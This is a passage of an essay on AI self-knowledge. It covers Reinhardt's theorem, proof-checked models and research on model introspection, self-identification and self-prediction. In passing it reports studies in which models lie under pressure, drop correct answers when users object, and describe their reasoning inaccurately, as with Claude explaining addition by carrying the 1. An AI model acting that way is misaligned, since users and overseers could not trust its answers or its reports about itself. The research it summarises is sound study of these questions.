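Reinhardt's proof that nobody can know "I am this machine" assumes that K is a definite set of sentences. A model's assertions depend on the prompt and on chance, so it may assert a sentence in one conversation and deny it in the next. If we count everything it might assert in some conversation, the set will include 0 = 1, because random sampling gives even absurd answers a small chance. We could instead ask "Is this true?" about each sentence in a fixed format at temperature 0, and count those that get a yes. If we also prevent rounding differences between runs, that set is definite. It is also finite, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text.

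The proof also assumes factivity, meaning that everything in K is true. This is false for language models, which make mistakes in mathematics. The proof assumes too that K contains whatever follows from its members, but a model may accept A and "if A, then B" and still reject B. Finally, it assumes that the reasoner knows that everything in K is true. Most models don't even claim this, since they readily state that they make mistakes.

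A model can therefore state correctly which program it is without contradiction, but this gives it no advantage over the idealized mathematician. The model can also write "everything I assert is consistent", but writing the sentence doesn't prove it. Theorems about all programs, such as Rice's theorem, still apply, so no model can always work out what an arbitrary program will print.

### A model with a proof checker

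The conditions come closer to holding if the model's mathematical claims count only when a proof checker accepts them. Suppose a model writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step, and the combined system establishes a sentence only when Lean accepts the proof. We fix Lean's axioms in advance and, as an idealization, let the system make endless fresh attempts of any length.

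If Lean's axioms are sound and its software has no bugs, the system establishes only truths, even if the model writes a lot of nonsense. If every token has some chance of coming next, each attempt has some chance of producing any given proof, and over endless attempts that proof is practically certain to appear. In the long run, the system will therefore establish exactly the theorems that follow from Lean's axioms, a set that is closed under logic.

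The weights don't affect which theorems the system can eventually establish. A good model might find in an hour a proof that would take a random typist longer than the age of the universe, but given unlimited time, both would establish the same theorems. In the sense that matters for Reinhardt's theorem, the system's program is any program that lists Lean's theorems. One such program goes through all possible proofs in order and is tiny compared with the model.

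The system can reason about this program. It can describe Lean's rules within Lean, as Gödel described PA's rules within PA, and prove many facts about what they allow. It can also prove that PA is consistent. But if Lean's axioms are consistent, it can't prove that they are, by the second incompleteness theorem. It is much like Alexander's machine, which knows its exact program but doesn't know that it is truthful. If the system had to approve a successor that relied on the same axioms, it would face the Löbian obstacle.

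Lean can also check facts about the weights, because they are a list of numbers. For example, the system could prove that a network with these weights makes "Paris" the most likely next word after a certain prompt. It can't prove that the network is running on a particular server, because that is a fact about the physical world, so it still needs the hash and the deployment record for that.

### What the numbers do

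A model with 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes. This is far more than current models can take in as text, so a model studying its own weights has to run other programs on the file, just as a human researcher does. Someone who knows that one weight is 0.0173 still doesn't know what that weight is for. Penrose argued that someone can know a learning robot's program through the procedure that produced it without understanding the result. A developer with a model's training code and data is in this position.

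*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge of a model's parameters (its weights) from knowledge of its policy, which is how likely it is to give each possible response. A model might predict its own answers well without knowing how its weights produce them.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

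### Which model am I?

Models can often identify their developer but not exactly which model they are. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four models that reason step by step before answering gave the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. Models without such reasoning identified themselves less reliably. *STEMMA* (2026) tested models with questions designed to mislead them about their identity. Those that misnamed their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

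An AI system may correctly say which model it is without having examined itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) points out that when GPT-4o says it is GPT-4o, it has probably learned this from its training or its instructions. A person could likewise know their birthday only because their parents told them.

Recognising their own writing is a harder test for models. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, with each of ten models writing a tenth of each set. They showed every text to all ten models and asked them to pick its author from a list of candidates. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the longer texts, only four of the models ever named themselves, and 97.7% of all answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these had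 written only 40% of the texts. GPT-5 once ruled itself out because it wrongly believed that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, presumably because its training data came from before the release.

*Forty Questions* shows that an outsider with a record of how 94 models answer can identify one of them by simple counting. The models in Bai and colleagues' test, which set a different task, had no such record of their own style, and their training didn't require them to keep one.

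Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found that 13 of 25 models internally mark text that appears in their own turns of a conversation. But anyone who controls the conversation can put text the model didn't write in those turns, so the mark doesn't show which model wrote the text.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They first recorded how Llama 70B responded to many prompts. They then trained it on questions about its own responses, such as "What would be the second character of your response?", and trained GPT-4o on the same data about Llama. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. More training examples never raised GPT-4o's score above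 about 35%. GPT-4o also predicted its own responses better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such a gap might come from differences between the models rather than from introspection. Testing both directions shows that the gap isn't due to one model being more capable, but each model may find responses like its own easier to learn. Another experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this objection. They trained GPT-4o further so that its responses changed, without teaching it to predict the new ones. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

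The advantage disappeared for longer responses. For example, models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes these predictions by working out its response internally and then reading off the property it was asked about. This could work for a one-word response but is unlikely to work for a whole story.

Later results are mixed. Naphade and colleagues asked models to predict things such as one of the first ten words of their answer, or what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Without special training, models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help predict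 its behaviour more than other models' explanations do. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison on two smaller models, using claims about what would change a model's answers, and found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested behaviour that matters more in practice, such as whether a model lies under pressure or abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often each would do such things in various situations, and correlated these predictions with what the models did. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 would mean not at all.

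| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
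| How other models behaved in the same situations | 0.53 |

The models seem to have predicted their own behaviour by applying a rough theory of how AI systems behave. The only reliable effect of asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general was that the models predicted less harmful behaviour. This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' result, since a model that can predict its next word may still be unable to predict how it will respond to an argument.

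Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so a trained model's predictions partly described the model as it was before training. A student who adopts "my program is consistent" as an axiom has a similar problem, because adding the axiom changes the program. The student's problem follows from logic, whereas the models' problem is a side effect of training that engineers might learn to avoid.

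### Noticing a planted thought

As a model processes text, each layer produces temporary numbers called activations. Researchers can change these numbers and test whether the model detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind that Anthropic first announced in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

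Lindsey obtained a pattern representing a word such as "dust" by recording a model's activations for that word and subtracting its average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The standard versions of Claude never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

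In another experiment, Lindsey placed the word "bread" in the model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from just before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Whether the model treated a word as its own seems to have depended partly on its earlier activations. This is a modest kind of self-recognition, and injecting a pattern can fool it.

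In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights are public. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 405B in 31.7%, with no false alarms in a small number of control trials. Both models were much worse at naming the concept, and 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". The models seem to have detected something unusual without being able to identify it. Some of the reports are suspect, since at one setting Qwen also claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands.

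Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether models can tell a change to their activations from a strange prompt. In some trials they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When Singh and colleagues offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart.

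Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect detection would not establish introspection in a strong sense. A system that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations were unusually large might be very reliable without examining its own thoughts. They compare real introspection to reflective programs, which can obtain descriptions of their own data and act on them. A program that uses Kleene's recursion theorem to reconstruct its own text has a similar ability. Whether language models have such an ability remains open.

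### Reading the activations instead

Researchers can often read from a model's activations what the model fails to report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight fairly small models and asked them whether anything had changed. Given one altered and one unaltered run, the models' answers would have picked out the altered one about 50.07% of the time, no better than chance. Ferrara also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. It detected alterations with 95.8% and 75% accuracy in the two models where he tested it.

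Gödel's theorems don't explain this failure, because training can remove it. In Ferrara's test, a model trained to report such alterations classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered runs correctly.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 32B at different points in training. They gave it nine sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked which one. Early in training, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model scored 11.1%, the same as guessing. By the end of this stage of training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. But when they altered the activations at a later layer, the finished model scored only 37.7%. The probe did better than chance even in networks with random weights, so the alteration leaves a trace that is easy to find. A model that learns to report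 it may still have no access to the rest of its computation.

A probe shows that information is present in a model but not how the model uses it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces part of the mechanism by which Gemma3-27B, a Google model, detects injected concepts. One group of internal features makes the model answer "No" by default. Other features respond to unusual activations and suppress the first group, which lets the model answer "Yes". Before developers trained it to be an assistant, the model could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. The paper also found that the trained model could detect more injections than it usually reported. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

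This is a detailed account of one small ability, and it took a team of researchers to produce. Like the study of how Claude adds, it relied on running the model and recording its activations, so it describes what the weights do on the inputs the researchers tried. Nobody can yet predict everything a model will do from its weights file. An AI agent with access to its own weights could use the same tools on a copy of itself, and might find that it doesn't add by carrying the 1, even if it says it does.
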